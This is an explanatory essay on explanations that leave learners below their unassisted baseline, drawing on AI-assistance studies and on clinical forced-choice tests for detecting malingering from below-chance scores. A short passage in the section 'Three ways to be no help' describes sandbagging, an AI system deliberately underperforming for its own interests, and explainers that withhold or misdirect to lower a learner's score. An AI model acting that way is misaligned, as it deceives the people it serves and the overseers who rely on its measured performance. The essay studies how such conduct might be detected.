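# Explanations that leave learners worse off than no explanation

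## What it means for an explanation to make a learner worse

People and AI systems give explanations to help the recipient do something better, such as solve a problem or judge whether a claim is true. Researchers test this by comparing scores with and without the explanation, and sometimes the scores are lower with it. For example, on a test of 100 two-option questions, a group with no explanation might average 60 correct answers, while a comparable group that reads an explanation first averages 45. The *explainer* is the person or AI system that gives the explanation, and the *learner* is the person or model that receives it and then takes the test. The *unassisted baseline* is the score that comparable learners reach on the same items with no explanation, which is 60 in this example.

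Another reference line in this example, at 50, is the *chance rate*, the score to expect from pure guessing. It is 1/k on items with k options (half on two-option items, a quarter on four-option items). The chance rate can be calculated from the test format alone, but the baseline depends on what the learners already know, so it must be measured, which introduces error.

The learners' baseline is easy to confuse with chance, and the example shows why the difference matters. A fall from 60 to 52 would put the learners below their baseline but still above chance. A score of 45 is below both, but it would be ordinary for a guesser and very unusual for someone who knew as much as these learners did without the explanation. A single learner who guessed on every item would score 45 or lower about 18 times in 100, while one who had a 60 per cent chance of getting each item right would do so about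 twice in 1,000.

### A formula for harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison with the baseline into a definition. They wanted to know whether rules discovered by a machine-learning program help people who read them, and they called the answer the explanatory effect:

effect = A_explained − A_unaided

A_unaided is a group's accuracy after learning a concept from a set of examples alone. The program works out a theory of the concept from the same examples, and A_explained is the group's average accuracy on new material after a short look at an explanation drawn from that theory. The *explanatory effect* is A_explained minus A_unaided. Ai and colleagues call a theory beneficial to the group when the effect is positive and harmful when it is negative. In the opening example, the effect is 45 − 60, or −15 points.

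This formula does not include the chance rate or the explainer's intent. A liar and a well-meaning explainer both score −15 if their learners lose 15 points. The explainer in the original work was a program that nobody had built to deceive, yet some of its explanations had a negative effect in a trial with a simple board game.

A related definition does take intent into account. In *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, Cope and McBurney (2023) score a learner's understanding between 0 and 1 and define effectiveness as the score at the end of the exchange minus the score at the start, which can also be negative. They add that an agent counts as an explainer, as opposed to a deceiver, only if it expects the change to be positive. A test can measure only the change that occurred, not the one the agent expected. Their measure of understanding also depends on quantities that no computer can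 calculate, so anyone who wants a number in practice has to use test scores instead.

The two definitions also use different baselines. Cope and McBurney compare a learner with the same learner earlier on, while Ai and colleagues compare two groups. Both groups worked through nine training positions in the game and saw which of the offered moves was right, but the "unaided" group received no explanations. The baseline in that study was therefore what people can teach themselves from labelled examples.

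Anyone who reports that an explanation made learners worse has to state what they were compared with, because the choice of comparison can change the result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a working paper on AI tools for fact-checking, gives a made-up example. People average 70 per cent on later claims after practising with the AI, 70 after practising without it, and 60 after no practice. The AI practice has no effect compared with practising without the AI, but a gain of 10 points compared with no practice. Similarly, a group that scores below people who practised on their own may still have improved on its own starting score.

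### With the explanation at hand, and later without it

Researchers can measure an explanation's effect by scoring learners' answers while the explanation is in front of them, or by taking it away and testing the learners on new items. Reports on AI assistance often conflate these two measures.

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had one language model teach another and tested separately whether explanations helped the student with the question being explained and with new questions. In the first set-up, the student saw the teacher's explanation of the question it was answering. A small student model scored 58 per cent on a set of reasoning questions when it relied on its own explanations and up to 63 per cent when it read those of a larger model. In the second set-up, the teacher explained a few examples but gave no help on the test questions. Accuracy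 on new questions rose from 55 to 61.6 per cent. Accuracy was 59 per cent when the student saw examples with answers but no explanations, so the explanations account for only part of that gain.

Both measurements moved the same way in those experiments, but they don't always. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. With a version much like ordinary ChatGPT, grades on the practice problems were 48 per cent higher. When the researchers took the tool away, the same students got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A second version, with prompts designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later loss. Both versions would have seemed successful from the practice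 grades alone.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the same reversal with adults and a much shorter exposure. In their first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Those who had been given the assistant solved 57 per cent of them, against 74 per cent for those who had worked without it. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that bar by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent but was still statistically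 significant.

The researchers gave the assistant the correct solution to every practice problem and did not ask it to mislead anyone, yet learners still ended up below the unassisted baseline. Comparing their scores with the chance rate would not reveal this loss, because people had to work out a fraction themselves and blind guessing would score close to zero. Much of the harm may have had little to do with the explanations themselves. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is only suggestive.

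Good scores with help also do not reliably predict good scores without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI assistance improved players' performance in a game scored in discs while they had it. Afterwards, the assisted players held only 0.25 more discs per game than players who had never had help, a difference well within the margin of error. Among 97 players, those who did better with assistance tended to do somewhat worse without it (a correlation of −0.307). Assisted players still rated their success in the unassisted round more highly than the comparison group did. Using logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that forecasts based on people's AI-assisted performance overestimate how well they will do alone.

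Trattner names the two measurements separately. The "tool-removal cost" holds a person's history fixed and compares performance with and without the tool. Trattner admits the label is slightly unfortunate, because a large value shows that the tool is useful now, not that anybody has lost a skill. The "epistemic transfer effect" holds the later test fixed and varies what people did beforehand. Trattner wants that test to use new claims and no AI, after a delay of perhaps one or two weeks. Few experiments meet these conditions. Each of the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes from start to finish. Ai and colleagues tested people in the same session as the training, on rotated and flipped board positions from an earlier test. Both studies fit the second kind of measurement because they took the help away, but they provide little evidence about lasting damage.

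The difference matters to anyone trying to infer a motive. If a learner answers wrongly with the explanation on the page, an investigator can check whether the explanation points to the wrong answer. If the learner fails later on new items, they may have picked up a false rule from the explanation. They may equally have skipped practice because help was there, which can happen even if nobody said anything false.

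### Three ways to be no help

An explainer that keeps back what it knows is *withholding*. Its learners gain little or nothing, so in the opening example they would score about 60. They would not drop to 50, because they still have the knowledge that got them to 60. *Misdirection* is deliberately steering learners towards wrong answers, which could well produce the 45 if it succeeds. In honest failure, the explainer tries to help but doesn't manage it. A dull explanation might leave the learners at 60, while a confusing one, or a clear one from somebody who is sincerely mistaken, might take them down to 45. We therefore can't identify the cause from the score alone, because honest failure could produce either a 60 or a 45.

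Withholding and misdirection are closely related to *sandbagging*, in which an AI system deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. Cacioli (2026) uses the word in roughly this way in *Below-Chance Blindness*, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that the system does this when a poor result may serve its interests. An explainer that withholds or misdirects can lower the learner's score rather than its own, while still answering every item correctly when asked directly.

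### The claim

The claim to be examined is this: a score below the unassisted baseline is evidence that the explainer misled the learner on purpose.

One might expect a lazy or ignorant explainer to be useless rather than harmful. If learners could get 60 without an explanation, an empty one should leave them there. To bring them down to 45, an explanation has to turn right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse, and the obvious candidate is an explainer that knows which answers are right and argues against them. Clinical psychologists reason similarly about people who may be faking memory loss. As Cacioli explains, ignorance produces scores at chance, while a score well below chance takes knowledge of the right answers.

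Calling a loss "evidence" that the explainer meant to mislead can be a modest claim or a strong one. The modest claim is that a loss is more likely when the explainer means to mislead than when it means well, so seeing one should raise suspicion by some amount. The strong claim is that a loss nearly settles the matter, as a score far below chance is supposed to do in the clinic, which is true only if honest explainers almost never cause such losses. Testing either claim requires measuring how often well-meaning explainers leave learners below the baseline. The fraction experiments suggest that a helpful assistant can cause such a loss in a quarter of an hour.

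## How forced-choice tests detect feigned impairment

Slick (1996), in *The Victoria Symptom Validity Test*, traces the clinical use of forced-choice tests to physicians who wanted to screen for conversion disorder, in which psychological processes produce blindness, deafness or similar symptoms without conscious faking. Slick credits the first report to Grosz and Zimmerman, who described a three-choice test for "hysterical" blindness in 1965. Denney (2008), in *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings*, lists an earlier paper, by Brady and Lind in 1961, among those that developed the method.

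Pankratz, Fausti and Peed applied forced-choice testing to deafness in 1975. In this kind of hearing test, the examiner plays a sound on half of the trials and asks each time whether there was one. Someone who hears nothing has to guess and will be right about half the time. People who are faking tend to get fewer than half right, as Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*.

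Tests like this are *forced-choice tests*, in which the examinee must choose one of a few given options on every item, guessing if necessary. Because examinees can't answer "I don't know," a real inability produces a predictable score.

In 1983 Pankratz extended the method to doubtful memory complaints. In his test, one of two coloured lights appeared, and the patient had to remember which one while working on another task for 15 seconds. Slick points out that a cautious faker can see how easy this is and will not miss enough items to be caught. Later designers therefore tried to make their tests look hard while keeping them easy. Clinicians now call these tests *performance validity tests* because they check whether someone's scores reflect their real ability, though older papers often say "symptom validity test". They mostly use them to look for *malingering*, which is feigning or exaggerating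 impairment for an external gain such as compensation.

### One administration

Hiscock and Hiscock's 1989 digit test was the model for several later tests. The examiner first tells the examinee that people with memory problems find the test difficult. She then shows a card with a five-digit number for five seconds. Five seconds after removing it, she shows a second card with the original number and a wrong one, and the examinee has to pick the original. The first or last digit is always enough to tell them apart.

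After 24 of these trials the examiner openly lengthens the delay to 10 seconds, and after 24 more to 15. She says that this makes the test harder, but for practical purposes it doesn't. Slick notes that healthy five-year-olds have obtained perfect scores. At the end she counts the correct answers in total and for each block of 24.

Orthey and colleagues retell a case from the original paper, in which Hiscock and Hiscock suspected a patient of faking. The patient scored at chance with the shortest delay and below chance with the two longer ones, whereas a five-year-old scored above chance with all three. The patient apparently made more mistakes when he thought the test had become harder.

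Later tests kept the two-way choice but changed the material. In the Portland Digit Recognition Test, the examinee counts backwards during the delay. The Victoria test that Slick developed has 48 items instead of 72, and half of its wrong numbers closely resemble the right ones, so those items look difficult. The Test of Memory Malingering uses line drawings. Examinees see all the drawings, then pick them out from pairs. They repeat the whole procedure and may do a third round of pairs after 15 minutes. The Word Memory Test uses pairs of words and also includes some genuine memory tests.

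### The binomial calculation

Each round of the Test of Memory Malingering has 50 two-choice items. Somebody who remembers nothing and guesses throughout can expect 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. The probability that a guesser gets s or fewer right is

P(s or fewer) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,s)] / 2^50

where C(50,i) is the number of ways to get exactly i of the 50 items right. For 18 or fewer, this comes to about 0.03. The probability is "one-tailed", which means that it counts only surprisingly low scores and ignores surprisingly high ones.

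A *below-chance score* is one too far below the chance rate to be plausibly explained by unlucky guessing. With the conventional limit of .05, that means 18 or lower on this test, because a guesser would score 19 or lower about 6 times in 100. The last column of the table gives the same probabilities for a hypothetical faker who deliberately chooses wrong answers often enough to have only a 40 per cent chance of being correct on each item.

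| Correct answers out of 50 | Probability for a guesser | Probability for a faker who gets 40% right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 18 or fewer | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 19 or fewer | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 20 or fewer | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 21 or fewer | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The distribution of scores from guessing is symmetrical, so 18 correct answers are exactly as unlikely as 32. Denney concludes that a score below chance shows as much ability as one the same distance above it. He gives an intelligence-based test of this kind, the Validity Indicator Profile, to criminal defendants who claim an intellectual disability. Some have pushed their scores so far below chance that they showed abilities well above the level they claimed.

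The number of items and options also matters. A faker who avoids every right answer needs only five two-choice items to score below the .05 limit, since a guesser misses all five about 3 times in 100. With four options per item it takes 11 items, because a guesser is more likely to miss each one. Detecting more cautious fakers, who deliberately get some items right, takes a longer test. The highest score that falls below the limit is 1 correct on 10 two-choice items and 41 correct on 100.

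The calculation assumes that a guesser is as likely to pick the right drawing as the wrong one. Miele (2012), in *True chance on the test of memory malingering (TOMM)*, checked this with 123 undergraduates and slightly modified versions of the test. Chance responding came out at 25 of 50, but people favoured one drawing over the other in many pairs. These uneven pairs don't undermine the method as long as they balance out overall. If anything, they narrow the spread of guessers' scores, making very low scores a little rarer than the formula implies.

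### Should the limit be .05 or .20?

The diagnostic criteria that Slick and two colleagues published in 1999 use the .05 limit. An examinee is a "definite" case if they score below chance on at least one forced-choice test, have a substantial external incentive, and there is no better psychiatric or neurological explanation. In *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, a paper on social security claimants, Binder and Chafetz (2017) argue for a limit of .20 instead, which would raise the cut-off on a 50-item test from 18 to 21.

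This change would raise the share of guessers who fall below the line from about 3 to 16 in 100, but fewer real patients than that may be misclassified. These error rates apply to people with no ability at all on the test, and Denney, commenting on the .05 limit, says clinicians never give the test to such people. A patient with a poor memory will still recognise some of the drawings. If she has even a 60 per cent chance of being right on each item, she will score 21 or lower less than once in 100 tests. The benefit could be large, since the hypothetical faker in the table would fall below the line about twice as often.

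The looser limit has two problems. First, clinicians often give several tests, and under the 1999 criteria a low score on any one of them is enough. Someone who guessed through three independent 50-item tests would have a 9 per cent chance of falling below the .05 cut-off at least once, but a 41 per cent chance with the .20 cut-off. Second, some honest examinees do answer more or less at random. When the developer of the Validity Indicator Profile tried it on 40 people with intellectual disabilities who were not in litigation, 32 gave invalid results on the nonverbal part, mostly because their answers were inconsistent or unrelated to the questions. Only one person's result looked like deliberate avoidance of right answers. The .20 limit is therefore easier to defend for a claimant with a mild head injury than for someone who may be unable to do the task.

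### Cut-offs well above chance

In practice, clinicians generally rely on an empirical cut-off rather than wait for a score below chance. Test developers base the cut-off on the scores of genuine patients, which are usually close to the maximum because the tests are so easy. Denney cites a group of 56 patients with severe brain injuries who averaged 98.3 per cent on a digit test. Among 71 people with acute, severe brain injury who took the Victoria test, 96 per cent got more than 44 of the 48 items right. A score of 35 out of 50 is therefore suspicious, even though very few people would score that high by guessing.

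Test developers typically choose a cut-off that at least 90 per cent of people who perform validly will pass, according to *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023). This percentage is the test's specificity. Its sensitivity is the percentage of invalid performances it detects, which averaged 69 per cent for well-researched tests in an earlier meta-analysis cited in the paper.

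The two kinds of cut-off can be far apart. The Victoria test has 24 hard items, so a score of 7 or lower is significantly below chance at the .05 level. An empirical cut-off that Denney discusses fails anyone who scores below 18. A patient with 17 correct would fail, even though 17 is as far above the chance score of 12 as 7 is below it.

Loring, Larrabee and colleagues reviewed the records of 374 patients who had taken this test at an academic hospital. Denney reports that, with the higher cut-off, 22 per cent of the patients with dementia failed, as did 16 per cent of those with cerebrovascular disease and 11 per cent of those with multiple sclerosis. These are poor results for a test meant to detect feigning. Denney also mentions a false-positive rate of 76 per cent among dementia patients on the Test of Memory Malingering.

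The meaning of a failed test also depends on how common invalid performance is where the clinician works. Denney gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. If 20 per cent of examinees perform invalidly, a fail correctly identifies invalid performance about two times in three. If 70 per cent do, a fail is correct 95 per cent of the time, but a pass is much weaker evidence of valid performance. Even a correct fail on an empirical cut-off shows only that the score does not reflect the person's ability, which could be because of fatigue or anxiety. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, a review, concludes that researchers still need to work out the meaning of scores below the cut-off but far above chance.

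### How often fakers score below chance

The same review calls a score significantly below chance the "sine qua non" of malingering, and *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes such scores as its best determinant. Taken literally, "sine qua non" is misleading, because many people malinger without scoring below chance. In Slick's experiments, as in most earlier ones, a below-chance cut-off had a specificity of 100 per cent but poor sensitivity. No honest participants fell below it, but many of the fakers didn't either. However, Denney mentions published cases of severely impaired patients who scored below chance with nothing to gain, which matter for the question of intent.

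Estimates of how many fakers the method catches vary widely. Orthey and colleagues estimate that in laboratory studies it catches 40 to 60 per cent of fakers and correctly clears about 95 per cent of genuine performers. But when researchers asked prison inmates and university students to fake impairment, some with coaching, only 11 per cent of the fakers scored below chance. The forced-choice test still separated fakers from honest participants better than the six other tests in that experiment, because many fakers scored suspiciously low without falling below chance.

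Outside the laboratory nobody knows for certain who is faking, so researchers can report only how often below-chance scores turn up. Denney and a colleague estimated that 25 per cent of people who claimed amnesia in criminal cases scored below chance. In a separate group of 105 criminal defendants whose cognitive abilities were in question, 54 per cent met the 1999 criteria for probable or definite malingering, but only 22 per cent did so with a below-chance score. If those classifications were right, a clinician who relied on below-chance scores alone would have missed more than half of the malingerers. The classifications are very uncertain, however, because the "probable" diagnoses rest partly on empirical cut-offs.

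The rate of below-chance scores also depends on the test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in a private-practice sample of 1,032 people with alleged brain injuries, alleged toxic exposure or chronic pain. The Portland test and the Word Memory Test produced below-chance scores about equally often, and the Test of Memory Malingering did so less often. Sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. A 1991 experiment that Slick describes suggests why. People asked to fake brain damage did worse on a version that only looked harder, presumably because they thought a real patient would fail it.

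Greve and colleagues also found that giving several tests was more likely to produce a below-chance score than giving one, and they recommend using more than one. Some increase would occur even if everybody guessed, because each extra test is another chance to get an unlucky score. At the .05 level, though, three tests would raise the rate among guessers to only about 9 per cent.

### Fakers who answer at random

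A faker who realizes that the examiner is looking for too many wrong answers can mix in enough right ones to score near chance. According to Orthey and colleagues, 45 to 50 per cent of participants in earlier experiments reported doing this. About 40 per cent had simply picked wrong answers, and fewer than 5 per cent had just answered correctly.

Orthey and colleagues then tested whether they could detect people who randomise. They asked students to pretend to be red/green colour-blind, gave them some information about the condition, including that both colours look grey, and warned them that tests would follow. In the main test, the students saw a red and a green rectangle 100 times and had to click on the green one each time. Of the 79 who had followed the instructions, 73 said afterwards that they had mixed right and wrong answers. The warning was meant to encourage this, so the proportion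 is a poor guide to ordinary examinees, but it shows how easily people find the strategy.

The researchers compared only those 73 fakers with 10,000 computer-generated sets of guesses. They measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen faker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser, where 0.5 is chance. The whole clinical method depends on the number of correct answers, but in the standard version of the test, detection based on that number was 0.53, barely better than chance.

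The order of the answers was more informative. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60 per cent of the time, whereas a random sequence switches about half the time. Counting the switches between right and wrong answers raised detection to 0.69. This method needs a long test because the expected excess over 100 trials is about 10 switches, or two standard deviations, but over 24 trials it is only about two, less than one standard deviation.

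For about half of the students, the researchers also varied how transparent the rectangles were. This makes no difference to someone who cannot tell the colours apart, but a faker may think it should. Some students made fewer mistakes when the colours were strong, and others made more. A check for either pattern reached 0.70. At the usual .05 level, it picked out 28 per cent of the fakers and 5 per cent of the simulated guessers. Counting switches no longer worked reliably in this version, perhaps because the students were focusing on the colours instead.

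Orthey and colleagues suggest using these checks as a second stage for people whose total score is not below chance. They expect the checks to work best for claimed problems with sight or hearing, where the examiner can repeat trials as often as necessary. Somebody who claims to have forgotten a crime is harder to test, because the examiner may have only a handful of questions to ask about the event.

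## What a below-chance score shows about intent

An examiner with too few questions to ask about a crime can also ask about the rest of the person's life. *What are the chances?* (Nuth, Marshall-Edwards and Webb, 2024) describes a New Zealand case of this kind, *R v Malik*. The defendant faced two counts of homicide, and after his arrest he showed amnesia, psychiatric symptoms and a wide range of cognitive problems. His lawyers had difficulty getting instructions from him, so the court ordered assessments of his fitness to stand trial. Nuth, one of the expert witnesses, gave him a forced-choice test written for the case, with 24 questions about his life and legal circumstances. The defendant got 4 right. Somebody who remembered nothing and guessed between two options each time would score 4 or lower about 8 times in 10,000.

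Getting from a score like this to a finding of malingering takes six steps:

1. Someone without the ability can only guess.
2. Guessing has a known success rate.
3. A score far below that rate requires information about the right answers.
4. The examinee used that information to avoid the right answers.
5. The avoidance was deliberate.
6. Its purpose was gain.

The binomial calculation helps only with the first three. The rest concern what the examinee did with the information, and why.

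### Honest ways to score below chance

Some people who guess favour the left-hand option, and others switch sides more often than a tossed coin would. These habits have little effect on the score if the examiner positions the right answers at random. On a 50-item test with 25 right answers on each side, someone who always chooses the left-hand drawing will score exactly 25. But a pattern in the answer key can distort the score. If the right answers alternate between left and right, an examinee who also alternates but starts on the wrong side will score 0 without knowing any of the answers.

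A preference for certain answers is harder to rule out, especially on a test written for one person. A man who has truly lost his memory can still pick whichever answer sounds more likely. If the examiner happened to write wrong answers that sound more plausible than the right ones, his guesses will be correct less than half the time. A guesser with a 40 per cent chance on each of Nuth's 24 questions would score 4 or lower about 1.3 per cent of the time, and one with a 30 per cent chance would do so about 11 per cent of the time. Malik's score is therefore hard to explain by a mild bias in the questions, but a strong bias could produce it.

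An examiner could check for this by trying the questions on people who know nothing about the defendant, much as Miele did for the Test of Memory Malingering. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* describes a more accurate way to estimate chance performance in hearing tests where the listener picks from a fixed set of answers.

A more common objection is that low intelligence could explain the score, and *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* answers it well. In a forensic psychiatric examination, a man gave ten wrong answers in a row to two-choice questions about coins that required three-digit addition. If he had been unable to add, he would have been right about half the time by guessing, and would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing all ten. The paper concludes that he could add and was pretending he couldn't.

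This reply deals with ignorance, but a mistaken rule can also produce ten misses. Suppose each question asked which of two piles of coins was worth more, and the more valuable pile always had fewer coins. Someone who sincerely believed that more coins meant more money would get every question wrong. The examiner can guard against this by varying the items so that no simple mistake leads to the wrong answer every time.

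Misreading the instructions can have a similar effect. An examinee who thinks she should point to the drawing she has not seen before will deliberately avoid the right answers, with no wish to look impaired. Her score will be near zero, and so reveal the mistake, only if her memory is good. If she recognises the old drawing 70 per cent of the time, she will score about 15 out of 50, which looks like a faker's score. The examiner has to check that she has understood the task, for instance with a few practice items.

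Each additional test gives a person another chance to score low through bad luck. *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (Sherman, Slick and Iverson, 2020) cites a survey in which experts reported using an average of eight validity tests in a forensic evaluation. If all eight were independent 50-item forced-choice tests, someone who guessed throughout would score 18 or lower on at least one of them about 23 per cent of the time. As with a single test, the risk is serious only for people with almost no ability.

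Such people seem to be rare. In *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, Erdodi (2023) examined results from 470 patients in the United States and Canada on two forced-choice tests. Nobody scored below chance, and all 40 patients with dementia scored above it. Given the exceptions Denney mentions, an examiner should still consider bad luck and misunderstanding before deception when a severely impaired patient scores below chance.

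### Could the avoidance be unconscious?

If the examiner can rule out these explanations, a score far below chance shows that information about the right answers influenced the examinee's choices. The examinee may not have been aware of this influence. In principle, the visual system of a patient with conversion disorder might register the right answer and steer her away from it without her knowledge. She would then score below chance while believing that she could not see.

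Ordinary eye examinations can also leave it unclear whether a patient is faking. Doctors diagnose "non-organic" visual loss when they can show that a patient sees better than he claims, for example because he walks smoothly into the room or flinches when the light gets brighter. A faker might do the same. *Acute bilateral loss of vision as organic manifestation of repressed psychological stress* reports the case of a man who lost his sight in both eyes after an accident. His doctors suspected conversion disorder because a psychiatrist found significant stress in his life, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that his eyes worked.

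Research on blindsight gives some reason to doubt that unconscious information can produce below-chance scores. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. *The nature of blindsight* describes an experiment in which a patient known as GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. He did well on the ordinary version of the task without being aware of the arrow, but scored only at chance when he had to reverse his answers. GY could not use the unseen arrow to choose the opposite of the correct answer, which is what somebody has to do to score below chance.

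That is a single patient, and his difficulty was following an experimenter's instruction. In conversion disorder, the avoidance would presumably have a separate psychological cause. Studies of patients with functional symptoms, which no neurological disease explains, are more relevant. Bigler's *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* cites a study of 43 people with medically unexplained symptoms who were not in litigation. Although 11 per cent failed validity tests, none scored at or below chance.

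*Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* (Pick, Millman and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups on a memory-based validity test: 50 people with functional seizures, 50 with functional motor symptoms, 50 with depression or anxiety, and 50 healthy controls. The groups passed at similar rates, even though the patients with functional symptoms reported more everyday lapses of memory and attention than the others.

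These results suggest that functional illness does not usually make people avoid right answers on memory tests. They are weaker evidence of how someone who believes she is blind would do on a vision test. Pick and colleagues excluded people whose main diagnosis was functional cognitive disorder, so memory was not their patients' main complaint either. Forced-choice scores are missing for patients who have a functional loss of the tested ability and nothing to gain from failing.

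Clinicians generally treat it as settled that a below-chance score shows intent. In the *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, which all 20 participants approved, Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021) say that scores significantly below chance indicate "a willful avoidance of the correct response". They also object to calling such a performance "poor effort", because the examinee is working fairly hard in the wrong direction. That effort makes deliberate avoidance more plausible, particularly on a test where the examinee must remember a number and then reject it dozens of times. It does not strictly rule out an unconscious process, and the inference of intent is safer for simple memory tests than for tests of blindness.

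Misjudging intent can harm the patient. Pozuelo Moyano, Tzartzas and Kokkinakis (2023), in *Clinical impact and misdiagnosis of functional ophthalmological symptoms*, describe a former accountant who became totally blind after a long period of facial pain. An expert psychiatrist diagnosed factitious disorder, in which people deliberately feign or induce symptoms without an obvious external reward, and the authorities suspended her disability income. In a longer report of the case, the diagnosis is functional blindness.

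### Failing on purpose is not yet a motive

Even if an examinee chose wrong answers on purpose, an examiner has to show that the motive was external gain before calling it malingering. A patient with factitious disorder may deceive the examiner just as deliberately without seeking such a gain, and a teenager who resents being tested might do so out of spite. According to Sweet and colleagues, experts believe that in ordinary clinical settings an oppositional attitude or a somatic disorder causes invalid results more often than malingering does, especially when the examiner has ruled out an external incentive.

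Sweet and colleagues say that the clinician must infer that the incentive is driving the behaviour. This is difficult in legal cases because everybody has an incentive. An injured worker who tells the truth stands to receive the same compensation as one who lies, so the incentive can't be used to tell them apart. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* found that malingering was more common in workers' compensation and head injury cases than in other types of case. This makes gain a more plausible motive in those settings, but it does not show what motivated a particular claimant.

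People may also have several motives at once. Sherman and colleagues give the example of someone who fakes a disabling head injury and receives both disability payments and more attention from family. An examiner would struggle to work out how much each mattered. Under their criteria, it is enough that most people would see the incentive as making an external gain, or escape from something unpleasant, more likely.

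### How the diagnostic criteria treat the score

The 1999 criteria, also by Sherman, Slick and Iverson, used a below-chance score to identify a "definite" case. According to *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, they also considered evidence from self-report.

In the 2020 revision, Sherman and colleagues dropped the "definite" category for three reasons. They had expected a significant proportion of malingerers to score below chance, but later research showed that only a minority do. The category implied that the diagnosis was less certain for someone who met every other criterion and failed several tests without scoring below chance. Finally, deliberate deception also occurs in factitious disorder.

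They still give a below-chance score a special role. The revised criteria require four kinds of evidence:

| What the examiner must establish | Examples |
|---|---|
| A clear and substantial external incentive | A legal settlement, disability payments, avoiding a criminal sentence |
| Feigning or exaggeration during the examination | One below-chance score, two or more failed validity tests, or a stutter that disappears when the examinee talks to the receptionist |
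| A marked discrepancy with other evidence | Medical records, social media, the usual course of the illness, or a reliable informant with little stake in the outcome |
| No other condition that fully accounts for the behaviour | Exclusions include moderate to severe dementia and an IQ below 60 |

A single below-chance score is enough to meet the second requirement, but a single ordinary failure is not when the examiner has given several tests, because honest people often fail one. Sherman and colleagues do not make this exception even for a score lower than that of every known genuine patient. Such a score is very strong evidence of an invalid performance, but it does not show that the examinee chose wrong answers on purpose.

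The last requirement partly concerns responsibility. Someone with severe dementia might avoid right answers without being able to understand the rules against malingering or follow them. A person with a milder condition can still be malingering. Under these criteria, a below-chance score therefore counts as proof of deception, but calling the deception malingering also requires an incentive, outside evidence and a check for other explanations.

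### Scores between chance and the cut-off

Bigler agrees that a score substantially below chance is decisive. He also regards a score near chance as clearly invalid, since someone who answers at random is hardly trying to do well. He has doubts about people who fail the empirical cut-off but score far above chance, who may make up as much as 20 per cent of a sample of brain-injured patients. If the cut-off is 45 out of 50, he asks whether a score of 44 really means that the performance was invalid.

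One of his cases is a former executive whose frontal and parietal lobes were severely damaged in a car crash. The man scored 78 per cent on a validity test with a cut-off of 85, and he bluntly told the examiner that he no longer cared about things. He had also been in litigation, so an examiner could have suspected malingering. But his family described apathy and a loss of drive, which are typical of frontal lobe damage, and either could explain a few careless errors.

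A study of 530 patients with multiple sclerosis, none of them in litigation, is also difficult to interpret. Bigler reports that 11 per cent failed a forced-choice test. When the examiners confronted patients about their low scores, 68 per cent of them improved enough to pass. These patients might have been exaggerating at first, or the confrontation might have made them pay attention.

Erdodi is much more confident about scores above chance. In his samples, more than 95 per cent of patients who passed all the other validity tests got a perfect score on the forced-choice tests, so he argues that even one error is a strong sign of an invalid performance. But this does not settle the question of intent, as Bigler's executive shows. Erdodi defined invalid performance by failure on other validity tests, and a patient too apathetic to concentrate might fail several of them. Only a below-chance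 score indicates by itself that the examinee was choosing the wrong answers.

### What the court made of the evidence

The experts in the Malik case disagreed about his mental state as well as his memory. A clinical psychologist saw strong evidence that he was feigning both mental illness and cognitive impairment, but thought malingering alone could not explain his behaviour, which might partly be a cultural expression of trauma. A psychiatrist found his presentation dubious but could not rule out psychosis, and on balance considered him unfit for trial. Two of the four experts who gave evidence at the hearing had changed their opinions over time.

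Nuth's custom test was most informative about Malik's claimed amnesia. Unless the questions were badly biased, his 4 correct answers out of 24 meant that he remembered a good deal about his own life. The score could not rule out trauma or psychosis, and Nuth and colleagues warn that people can feign symptoms and still have genuine, even significant, impairment. Malik also scored significantly below chance on an established validity test, which makes a flaw in the new questions a less likely explanation. He was facing two homicide charges, so he had an obvious reason to seem unfit.

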